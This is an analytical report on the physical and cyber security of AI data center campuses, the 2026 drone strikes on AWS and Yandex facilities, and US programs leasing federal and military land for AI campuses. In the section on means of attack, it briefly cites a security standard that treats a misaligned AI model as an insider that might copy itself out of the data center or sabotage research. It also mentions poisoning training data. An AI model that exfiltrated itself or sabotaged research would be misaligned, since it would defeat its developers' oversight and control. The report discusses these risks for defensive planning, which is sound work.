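# Siting AI data centers on federal and military land and hardening them against attack

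## What an AI data center consists of and what could be done to it

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialized chips that train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. The largest are AI campuses, where several data center buildings on one site share power, cooling and network links. Such a campus often draws at least a gigawatt (a billion watts), which is enough power for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Since 2025 the US government has offered private companies land for AI data centers at Department of Energy sites and on military bases. Others have proposed giving the campuses armed guards and air defenses and hardening them, which means building or altering them so that an attack does less damage. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain,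 the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of AI work, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

### The parts of an AI campus

Most campuses take electricity from transmission lines at more than 100,000 volts, while the servers, which stand in cabinets called racks, commonly run on direct current at about 54 volts. Much of the electrical equipment on the site is there to make this conversion. NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026), a draft from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes the usual sequence. Main power transformers cut the voltage to between 13,800 and 34,500 volts, distribution transformers lower it to about 400 volts, and power supplies at the racks convert it to direct current. Some campuses also generate their own electricity. OpenAI's Stargate campus in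 Abilene, Texas, was to start on gas turbines on the site and connect to the grid later. Campuses with their own power plants nearly always connect to the grid eventually, and so they have a substation too.

When the main power supply fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the computers to batteries without a break. *Large Loads*, by the grid engineers Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026), puts the battery time in very large data centers at one to two minutes, which gives diesel generators time to start and take over the load.

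Sites that mainly train models often do without much of this backup power. A training run periodically saves a snapshot of its progress, called a checkpoint, so a power cut loses only the work done since the last one. Meier and colleagues report that operators therefore tend to leave the training chips without UPS batteries, which would cost more than the lost work is worth. NERC adds that some AI training sites have no backup for a large part of their load. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, notes in its *Methodology* that generator capacity far below peak demand is increasingly common at the largest sites.

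Short interruptions to training are routine. A training run needs all its machines, so one failed machine stops the whole run, and this can happen tens of times a day. A long outage would do more harm, because a campus without power for a month loses a month of training, however good its checkpoints are.

Nearly all the electricity turns into heat. A standard rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and air can't carry that much heat away. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes how a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, then leaves the rack and passes its heat to water, which flows out of the computer halls to chillers or evaporative cooling towers. If the cooling and its spare units both fail, the operator has to shut the computers down to save them. Pumps and chillers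 usually have a separate power distribution system from the computers, so an attacker could stop the work by disabling either system.

An AI data center has to release its heat into the open air, so its cooling equipment stands on roofs or around the buildings. Epoch AI's analysts find AI data centers in satellite images by looking for that equipment, rows of diesel generators and a substation, and on a sharp image they can count the fans on each chiller. This makes a campus almost impossible to hide. The campus also depends on this visible equipment. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline, so an attacker doesn't have to damage the chips.

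At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, separate network layers carry traffic inside a rack, across the site and between sites, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Cutting the long-distance fiber would stop a campus from answering users' queries. A training run inside the campus could in principle continue, but a run that spans several campuses could not. A site that drops out of such a run signals the others to pause.

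### Why training favors large sites

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is a single calculation split across a very large number of chips. In each cycle the chips make predictions from a batch of data, measure the errors and adjust the model. They have to exchange results as they go, and any delay wastes time, so there is good reason to put them close together. A single site also needs only one set of permits and has fewer links that can fail. In late 2025, Epoch AI's best guess was that companies would keep training at single sites for about two more years, though its analysts were far from sure. Spreading the work across several sites, however, lets a company use spare electricity wherever it is available.

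Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes sites that work together on one training job. The company has built a dedicated long-distance network to join them, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). A single strike would destroy less of such a system than of a single large site, but would still interrupt all of it for a while.

Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026 the largest AI data center by power was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach more than twice the New Carlisle site's power in 2028.

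Epoch AI estimates capital costs at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, which would put New Carlisle at about $39 billion. This figure is rough because Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, and it applies the same cost per gigawatt whatever chips a site uses. Servers and network equipment would account for about $27 billion of the total, and land, buildings and utility works, including transformers and chillers, for the other $12 billion. Most of the value is therefore in indoor equipment that depends on cheaper equipment outside.

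### Four things to protect

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out confidentiality, integrity and availability, which computer security has long distinguished, as objectives for AI developers. With the physical plant included, a defender has four assets to consider.

The buildings and chips are the obvious targets. Losing them would be expensive, and the wait for replacements would probably be worse. Thieves may also want the chips, and Brookings points out that some standard Nvidia processors are small enough to smuggle.

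A loss of power or cooling can stop a data center even if every chip is intact. How much an outage matters depends on what the campus is doing. A training run can resume from its last checkpoint, but a government office that relies on a model for daily decisions loses the use of it unless another site can take over.

An attacker could also steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them gets the model without paying to train it, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights breaks nothing, and the owner may not notice it. The size of the weights gives some protection. They fill terabyte-size files, so nobody can memorize them and sneaking them out over a network is hard, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of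 weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but this is limited reassurance because a successful theft could go unnoticed.

The fourth asset is the integrity of the models trained on the campus. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists ways to corrupt them, such as poisoning the training data or altering the training code or the tests that developers use to judge the result. The campus would keep running normally, and the harm would come later, when a model behaves as the saboteur intended and possibly passes the problem on to models it helps to train.

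Protecting one of these assets can expose another. Thiergart and colleagues want each protected copy of the weights to stay within a single facility, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. They concede that this might make training across several sites infeasible. Keeping the weights secret is therefore a reason to build one big campus, while a defender worried about missiles would prefer several smaller ones.

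### Means of attack

Small drones are the cheapest aerial weapon. They are mostly battery-powered, carry a few kilograms at most and usually take off within several kilometers of the target, so the attacker or an accomplice has to be nearby. One-way attack drones carry a warhead and destroy themselves on the target. The larger models look like small propeller aircraft and can fly hundreds of kilometers or more. Cruise missiles have jet engines, often fly low and carry much heavier warheads. Ballistic missiles climb under rocket power and come down at several times the speed of sound. Both kinds of missile are mainly weapons of states.

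Ground attacks range from a rifle shot at a transformer to an armed assault. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have already launched homemade explosives at data centers' generators and other outdoor equipment. Data centers are hard to guard partly because of their size; the Abilene site covers 875 acres.

Cyberattackers may target the computers or the systems that control cooling and power. IAPS also warns of attackers who tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before it is installed. Insiders are people with authorized access who steal, sabotage or help an outsider. Many people have access to a gigawatt campus before it opens; about 3,000 were working on the Abilene site in July 2025. Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model as an insider, because it might try to copy itself outside the data center or sabotage research.

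Set against the four assets, these means have very different reach:

| Means | Buildings and chips | Continuous operation | Secrecy of weights | Integrity of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | Local damage, mostly to outdoor equipment | Outage if it hits power or cooling | Slight: could carry a radio receiver close to a building | None |
| One-way attack drone | Can wreck part of a building | Outage, possibly long | None | None |
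| Cruise or ballistic missile | Can destroy a building and the chips in it | Long outage | None | None |
| Ground attack | Gunfire or explosives against chosen equipment | Outage | Possible if intruders reach the servers | Possible, but needs time and skill inside |
| Cyberattack | Possible through cooling or power controls | Outage without visible damage | Serious threat | Serious threat |
| Insider | Sabotage at a well-chosen point | Outage at a well-chosen moment | Serious threat | Serious threat |

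Almost all the harm that drones and missiles do falls under the two left-hand columns. Interceptor missiles may save a campus from destruction, but they don't protect its model weights from theft. Disconnecting the computers from outside networks makes theft much harder but leaves the chillers as exposed to attack as before.

The table does not show how likely each attack is. For a campus inside the United States, the most destructive means of attack are probably the least likely. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, expect national borders to protect American and Chinese sites from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks." The American Security Project judges that a physical attack on a data center in the United States is more likely to come from US persons than from a foreign state, and cites industry surveys in which insider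 breaches are five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders. Such surveys mostly cover ordinary data centers and ordinary crime, so they provide little evidence of what a hostile government would do to a $39 billion campus in a crisis.

### The five jobs of protection

Protection can deter an attack, detect it, block it, limit the damage or help the owner recover. Few measures do more than two or three of these.

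Deterrence discourages attackers by threatening punishment or making success look unlikely. Congress has ordered a Defense Department study, due in December 2026, of how to deter cyberattacks on defense data systems and the infrastructure behind them. Detection includes radar, cameras and the monitoring of networks and staff. It is worth little unless somebody can act on the warning in time, so Thiergart and colleagues want several layers of controls to improve the chance of noticing intruders before they reach the protected area. Fences, guards, interceptors and network barriers block attacks.

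Measures to limit damage assume that some weapons will get through. Thick walls help, and so does distance between buildings or between a transformer and its spare. Data centers already have plenty of spare equipment, but engineers chose it to cover breakdowns. The World Economic Forum (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that cloud companies design for failed components and outages, not for physical destruction by drones and missiles. A spare chiller next to the main one can take over when a bearing wears out, but one warhead may destroy both.

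Recovery is the stage that differs most from asset to asset. An interrupted training run can resume from a checkpoint, ideally one with a copy at another site. Destroyed chips have to be replaced. The surest backup is a complete duplicate of the campus, which costs about as much as the original. A corrupted training run can be recovered only if the operator finds out when the corruption began and still has a clean copy from before then. The theft of model weights cannot be undone, so their protection has to succeed at the earlier stages.

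The first question for the American proposals is what federal land adds. A military base already has a perimeter and armed guards, and it might deter an attacker, but a private tenant may not get the full benefit of these protections, and a fence does not stop a missile or a hacker. The second question is what hardening adds, on or off a base, alone or with air defenses. Writing about campuses overseas, Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, drone jamming and air defense systems, but doubts that even these would reliably protect a site from sustained swarms of cheap drones or the loss of outside power.

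## What the 2026 strikes on data centers damaged

### Amazon in the UAE and Bahrain

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by launching missiles and drones at Israel and American allies in the Gulf. Within two days, Iranian drones had damaged three data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing power and storage.

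AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. The Associated Press reporter Kelvin Chan explains in *Iran's revenge* (2026) that the zones in a region are well apart, but within 100 kilometers of each other so that data can pass between them with almost no delay. Customers who spread their work over several zones should be able to keep running when one fails.

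On March 1, at about 4:30 p.m. Dubai time, "objects" hit a data center in mec1-az2, one of three zones in AWS's UAE region, and started a fire, according to the company's first notices, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters shut off the outside power and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. A second zone, mec1-az3, failed the same day. AWS at first expected recovery to take several hours, then at least a day, and later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its UAE facilities.

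A drone came down near an AWS facility in Bahrain without hitting it, and a whole zone lost power. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* dates all three incidents to March 1. But the AWS notices preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), an outage tracker's log, first mention trouble in Bahrain at 05:56 UTC on March 2, so the drone probably came down overnight or that morning. Power was still out there a day and a half later. Across the two countries, AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

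About 60 AWS services failed or ran badly. Businesses that reported disruptions included the ride-hailing company Careem and several of the UAE's largest banks, according to Tom's Hardware.

*Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reports that on March 24 AWS confirmed to AFP a new disruption in Bahrain, without saying which site it affected or how badly. In a forum post, *Lost all transactions made on the 23.03.2026* (2026), one software firm said it had moved all the customers it hosted in Bahrain to Europe, but its backup was about 20 hours old, so they had to re-enter the missing work.

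On April 1, Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack. The ministry did not name the company, but a source told the Financial Times that it was Amazon (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). The same day, the database company MongoDB, a customer of Amazon Web Services, told its users that their systems in Bahrain had stopped working. Users could not move those systems or restore them from backups kept in Bahrain, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026).

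Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed on April 2 to have struck Amazon in Bahrain and an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Khaleej Times' *'Fake news'* (2026) reports that Dubai's government called the Oracle claim false. Two days later, the government confirmed that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of an Oracle building. Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* (2026) describes the building as Oracle's office and the damage as limited, so damage to an Oracle data center remains unconfirmed.

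Pingoru's log misleadingly marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on April 21. On April 30 AWS said that restoring service in both countries would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. On September 15 AWS gave up on recovering some of the data. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, quotes the two notices, which cover everything stored only in mec1-az2 and everything stored only in the Bahrain region, regardless of zone. That is a wider loss than the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes, which is data held only at two facilities. Most customers had already moved elsewhere using backups or copies they could still reach.

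Work on the rest of the UAE region was continuing in September. By then, according to the notice reproduced by StatusGator, AWS also counted mec1-az1, which had kept running in early March, as an affected zone. AWS promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

### Ukraine and Russia

In late September, Russian attacks damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers and equipment belonging to two large telecom companies. One strike, on September 23, disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Russia claimed that the data centers served Ukraine's armed forces.

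Ukraine retaliated against Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs taxi, payment, email and cloud services. Its drones hit three of the company's six data centers in four days:

- Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on the night of October 7–8. The attack started a fire and Yandex shut the site down.
- Kaluga, southwest of Moscow, on October 9. Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026) quotes the company's admission that it had lost several modules entirely.
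- Vladimir, east of Moscow, on the night before October 11. The whole site went down.

The first strike happened overnight, so some accounts date it to October 7 and others to October 8. The three sites have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly a ninth of what the computers at New Carlisle can draw.

The effects went well beyond Yandex's own products. Its cloud business had about 64,000 customers, including retailers and internet providers. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports trouble at an airport, at news sites and with glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes. Some Yandex Pay users could not access their money. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis.

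Yandex got its software running again much faster than it could replace its equipment. It had restored the key functions of all its services by October 29, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). On November 10 it announced that it had recovered 97.16% of cloud customers' data but lost the other 2.84%. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used the company's backup tools lost nothing. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that by December 2 Yandex had also restored access to 99.99% of the files on Disk, its file storage service.

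New equipment could take up to six months to arrive, an unnamed industry source told the newspaper Kommersant, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Experts cited in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) say restoring the infrastructure could take months or years.

Two of the sites also housed the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI models, two in Sasovo and one, called Galushkin, in Vladimir. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI, because the supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Ten days later Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company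 Says* (2026). They were not yet back in operation. Yandex had reasons to play down the damage, but if its account is true, it still lost at least two weeks of work on its largest AI machines.

In the week of October 12, Ukraine also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Euronews also reported a strike on a server farm of the social network VKontakte, which brought the number of Russian regions affected to five. The attacks continued into November, according to Ветохин's *Восстановление после атак* (2026).

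### Explosion, fire, water and lost power

AWS listed the kinds of damage without saying how much each contributed, but the course of events gives some clues.

A drone can shut down a data center without hitting it. After the near miss in Bahrain, the computers went down when the power supply failed, and AWS expected to have to repair cooling and power systems before it could restart them. In the UAE, firefighters cut the power. Backup batteries and generators can't keep a data center running when firefighters need the electricity off.

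Fire and water may have done more of the lasting harm. AWS reported a fire on the first day in mec1-az2, the only UAE zone whose data it has written off. In September, AWS was still trying to recover data in mec1-az3, the other zone that went down that day. The Bahrain region stopped working altogether around the time of the April fire. This evidence is weak, because one drone may have hit a worse spot than another, and AWS has not said which buildings the water damaged.

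The Sasovo site burned, but Yandex says the two supercomputers there survived. If so, a fire in one part of a data center can leave the chips in another part intact, though the operator may still have to close the whole site.

The blast itself also appears to have done some of the damage. AWS reported structural damage, and Yandex blames its lost data on "critical damage to equipment" without saying what caused it.

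### What the air defenses did

The drones got through even though the UAE was shooting others down. 404 Media cites an Emirati count of 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and more than 540 drones in Iran's attack on the country. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in wars, records that debris from drones shot down over Dubai injured at least two people on the morning of March 1, hours before the fire at AWS.

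Weapons that get past the defenses are called leakers. If a single drone hit each of the two UAE facilities, the leakers that disabled two-thirds of the region's zones made up less than half a percent of the drones Iran sent. The figure shows that a country can stop nearly all the drones in a large attack and still lose a data center. It doesn't measure how well the defenses protected the two facilities, because nobody outside the two governments is likely to know how many drones Iran aimed at AWS.

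Debris from a successful interception can also do damage. In early April, burning debris stopped operations at the Habshan gas facilities in the UAE, according to Airwars. The debris that hit Oracle's building only marked the facade, but a data center with rooftop chillers might have suffered more damage.

Less is known about the defenses around the Yandex sites. After the third strike, Russia's digital minister said that his ministry and the Defense Ministry were discussing how to protect them, which suggests that the sites had little point defense (air defense dedicated to a single site). The first strike gave Yandex and the Russian military warning, but strikes still hit Kaluga the next day and Vladimir two days after that.

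AWS data centers have guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but these are meant for intruders and gave no protection against the strikes.

### Why spare capacity ran out

Cloud companies plan for breakdowns, which mostly happen independently of each other. If each of three zones fails on one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, two will be down on the same day only about once in 900 years. An operator could reasonably decide not to pay for protection against that, but an attacker can disable two zones in an afternoon.

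| Operator | Loss it had planned for | Loss it suffered | Data it could not restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS in the UAE | One zone of three | Two zones on the first day | Data held only in mec1-az2 |
| AWS in Bahrain | One zone | One zone in March and a second in April, which took the region offline | Data held only in Bahrain |
| Yandex | One site of six | Two sites shut and a third damaged within four days | 2.84% of cloud customers' data |

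Yandex had practiced for the loss of a data center by regularly switching off one of its six and moving the load to the others, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, which cites BBC News Russian. But the strikes hit half its sites, and the rest did not have enough room to take over their load. After the third strike, Yandex's cloud service went into emergency mode, and the company advised customers to rent capacity from its competitors.

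The zones of an AWS region have to be close together for data to pass quickly between them, which puts them within reach of the same drones. They also depend partly on one another to operate. In early March, some services in the undamaged UAE zone faltered because they relied on the other two.

Copies kept far away worked much better. On March 2 AWS advised customers in Bahrain to back up their data outside the region if they could. They had about four weeks to do this before the region went offline. They were lucky, in a sense, because a heavier first strike would have left them no time. A backup also saves only the data that existed when it was made, as the firm with the 20-hour gap learned.

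Yandex has since made backups the default and opened availability zones at secret locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

### How much of this applies to a campus in the United States

All the sites were in countries at war or under attack, and within range of an enemy's long-range drones, unlike a campus in Indiana. To attack that campus, a hostile state would need very long-range missiles or would have to launch drones from a ship, a neighboring country or American soil. Drones small enough to smuggle in would probably carry much less explosive. The 2026 strikes are therefore little guide to how likely such an attack is. They are better evidence of what happens when a weapon hits a data center, because American data centers depend on the same kinds of power and cooling equipment.

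Recovery might go faster in the United States. AWS had to repair its sites during a war, and in Bahrain new attacks undid any progress it had made. If a site in Indiana were attacked once, crews could start repairs as soon as it was safe. Yandex's six-month wait for equipment is also a poor guide, since restrictions make it hard for Russia to buy Western hardware. An American operator would not face those restrictions, but it might need to replace far more equipment, and of the newest kind.

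AWS and Yandex customers permanently lost data that they had not copied elsewhere. A company that trains AI models can guard against that by keeping checkpoints at a second site, but lost computing time would be harder to replace. Yandex could restore its email and taxi services on its surviving servers because such services can run on whatever machines are free, but a large training run cannot, and few companies keep a second campus idle in case they lose the first.

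Yandex's supercomputers are the closest case to an AI campus, and their case suggests that chips may be easier to save than the power and cooling they need. Yandex could move its machines to another building, but New Carlisle's operator would have nowhere to move its machines because no empty site has a gigawatt of power and cooling available. Keeping the location secret is not very practical either, because anyone can find such a campus in satellite images.

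The Council on Foreign Relations considers size a weakness because a large, fixed site is hard to defend, and notes that the UAE's planned ten-square-mile AI campus is reportedly under review. But a drone that can shut down a single cloud data center would damage only a small part of a campus with many buildings, unless it hit something they all share, such as the main substation.

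## How federal and military land is leased for AI data centers

Under the land programs that began in 2025, the US government leases sites to private companies, which pay for the data centers, build them, run them and eventually take them down. By early December 2026, the Energy Department and the Army had announced private partners for five sites, none of which had a working data center.

### The Biden and Trump orders

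President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14141, on AI infrastructure, on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. He told the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three sites that private companies could lease for the largest AI data centers. The companies would have to add enough clean power to match what they used and follow physical, computer and supply-chain security standards for the buildings, equipment and model weights.

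President Donald Trump revoked that order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. Trump told the Defense, Interior and Energy departments to find sites, simplify environmental reviews and hold competitions for leases, according to CoStar's *Pentagon’s real estate mission*. The Commerce Department was to arrange financial support and the Environmental Protection Agency was to simplify permits, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). The Department of the Air Force uses the order's minimum project size, which is more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand and at least $500 million of investment.

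Trump's order has less on security than Biden's. It makes leases on military bases subject to considerations of security and "force protection", the military's term for protecting its people and property from attack, but sets no standard for the tenant to meet. Each agency has to write its own requirements into its solicitations and leases.

### From a list of sites to a signed lease

The military uses enhanced use leases, which are long leases of land that a service owns but does not currently need. Under the statute that authorizes them, 10 U.S.C. 2667, the tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind through services, construction or equipment. Leases are normally limited to five years, but the secretary of a service can approve a longer one by finding that it would promote the national defense or the public interest. The service can revoke a lease at any time unless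 its secretary waives that right on the same grounds. Anyone lending billions of dollars for a building on the land would presumably insist on the waiver.

Such leases also cover projects other than data centers. Hanwha Defense USA plans to build a $1.3 billion munitions factory on land leased this way at an Army base in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

The statute covers only the military departments, so the Energy Department has to rely on other powers. Both follow roughly the same steps:

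1. The agency asks companies what they would want to build, usually through a formal request for information.
2. It chooses sites and marks out parcels of land.
3. It publishes a solicitation that describes the land, the minimum size of a project and what bidders have to promise.
4. It selects a bidder, who gains the chance to negotiate, often exclusively, but no right to the land.
5. The two sides negotiate the rent and other terms.
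6. The agency reviews the project's effects under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).
7. The two sides sign the lease, and the company can build.

Being selected does not give a developer a lease, though news reports often treat selection as a deal. In its solicitation, the Department of the Air Force calls the winner a "potential lessee" until both sides have signed, and warns that negotiations may fail. The Air Force intends to complete the environmental review before it enters into a lease, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. An Army spokesperson made the same commitment to the news site Truthout, which reported it in *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers*.

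The steps can overlap. At Fort Bliss in Texas, the Army planned to sign a term sheet, a summary of the main terms, and begin the environmental review almost immediately after. It hoped to finish the review by the end of 2026. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, objected to this timetable in a letter to the secretary of the Army, arguing that a proper review needs settled plans for power and water, which she said the Army did not yet have (Escobar, 2026, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*).

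### The Energy Department's sites

The Department of Energy owns large tracts of land, much of it left over from making nuclear weapons. In April 2025 it listed 16 sites that could host AI data centers. In July it chose four of them to offer to companies: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It said data centers and power plants there would make the grid more reliable, strengthen national security and reduce energy costs.

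The department invited proposals for three of the sites in September 2025 and for Paducah in November. Developers would have to build, run and decommission the projects and arrange their own grid connections. Nuclear News lists the criteria for the first three sites as technological readiness, financial viability and plans for permits.

The Savannah River Site once produced plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for those weapons, offered ten tracts there totaling 3,103 acres. On July 20, 2026, it selected the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases. Amentum plans a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of on-site generation, using natural gas at first and nuclear power later. NNSA (2026) states that the selection is not a final lease award and any agreement still has to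 pass safety and security evaluations.

**Paducah.** The government enriched uranium here until 2013. On July 29, 2026, the Department of Energy announced a privately funded project worth more than $100 billion. The investment firm Brookfield would develop and run a 1.8 GW campus, and the power company NextEra Energy would build 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of battery storage. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives 2031 as the completion date and notes that Kentucky's utility regulator still has to approve the power agreement.

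Former industrial sites are often polluted. The Paducah cleanup, which covers a large plume of contaminated groundwater, should last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). If both schedules hold, the data center will have been running for more than 30 years when the cleanup ends.

In March 2026, four months before it announced the Paducah project, the department announced one at **Portsmouth**, a former enrichment plant in Ohio that was not among the four sites chosen in July 2025. The department promotes the planned campus as the world's largest AI data center. In late August, a department spokesperson said it was concentrating on completing and signing the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah, so neither was final.

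The same spokesperson said the department was turning down the proposals it had received for Oak Ridge, at least for now. In *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, Pounds reports no explanation beyond the wish to put resources elsewhere. The two parcels cover 95 and 150 acres, and 83 acres of the larger one belong to a national historical park. Their small size may have counted against them, since the Abilene campus is several times larger than either.

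**Idaho.** The department offered about 44,000 acres here, far more than at any other site, and asked for initial proposals by November 7, 2025. Idaho's place in the program is unclear because the department has decided to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky.

### The Air Force's offers

The Air Force was the first military service to offer land. On October 15, 2025, it invited proposals for 3,101 acres on five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. Two-thirds of the land is at Edwards, according to Breaking Defense. Leases could run for up to 50 years, or longer if the government decided that a longer term would promote national defense or otherwise serve its interest (Mesch 2025, *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*).

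The Air Force wanted cash rent at market value, plus a single payment of about $250,000 for its administrative costs. Developers had to obtain and pay for all their own power, water and other services. If they built a power plant, the Air Force wanted first refusal on its electricity during a grid outage. The Air Force did not promise to use the data centers, and the Department of the Air Force says they will "primarily support commercial use."

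The results have been poor so far. The Air Force expected to select companies in January 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. The companies still competing at Arnold told the Air Force that they would not submit detailed proposals, which were due May 29 (Miller, in *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*). They gave no public reason. In December, In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* counted two real deals among at least a dozen bases the military had identified as possible sites. One was the Army's project at Fort Bliss. The other was probably the Army's project at Dugway, which would mean the Air Force had none.

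In February 2026, the Air Force also asked for expressions of interest in land in Alaska. In April it offered 4,700 acres at three installations: Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson in Anchorage, Eielson Air Force Base near Fairbanks, and Clear Space Force Station, an 11,500-acre site about 80 miles southwest of Fairbanks. It set a June 29 deadline for proposals and again asked for payment in cash.

### The Army's projects

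The Army invited proposals in December 2025 and announced two selections on March 26, 2026. The investment firm Carlyle won the right to negotiate for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, on the edge of El Paso. CyrusOne, a data center company owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, won the same right for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground, a remote test site in Utah. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) projects initial operation in fiscal year 2027 at Fort Bliss and fiscal year 2029 at Dugway.

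The Army's leases would run for 50 years. The Army wants to use a share of the computing capacity instead of receiving cash, and the developers could sell the rest. At Fort Bliss, Carlyle would use most of the data center for its own business, and the military would have a more secure section.

Rent paid in computing is hard to value. Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Truthout that developers could get a "sweetheart deal" at well below market rates. The law requires in-kind rent to be worth at least as much as the market rent, but whether a lease meets that test depends on the price the Army puts on the computing. A fixed number of today's chips would be worth very little in year 20 of a 50-year lease, so the Army would need a right to newer equipment. The final lease terms are not public.

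Fort Bliss is the larger project. Army officials want about 100 MW of computing there by the end of 2027 and say the complex would need 3 GW by 2029. The local utility, El Paso Electric, has about 2.9 GW of generation across its whole territory. In April 2026 the Army had not decided whether the utility or an independent company would supply the power, or whether the data center would connect to the local grid. Officials thought gas turbines were the most likely power source. A month later, Escobar's letter gave the project's size as close to 2.5 GW, so that was apparently still uncertain.

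The Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, a tribe that opposes the Dugway project, says the project would use 500 megawatts, but the Army has not confirmed this figure. Banta (2026), in *The Army greenlit a large data center in Tooele County*, found in December that the local county still listed the project as conditional, with no final deal.

Reports conflict on whether the Fort Bliss land has been leased. In These Times wrote in December that it "has been leased" to Carlyle, but this may refer only to the March selection, which the Army described as "not yet final." No signing date is public.

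The Army made a larger offer in November 2026, covering unused land on nine bases in nine states. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, lists them:

- Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington
- Fort Bragg, North Carolina
- Fort Hood, Texas
- Fort McCoy, Wisconsin
- Fort Rucker, Alabama
- Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas
- Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky
- Tooele Army Depot, Utah
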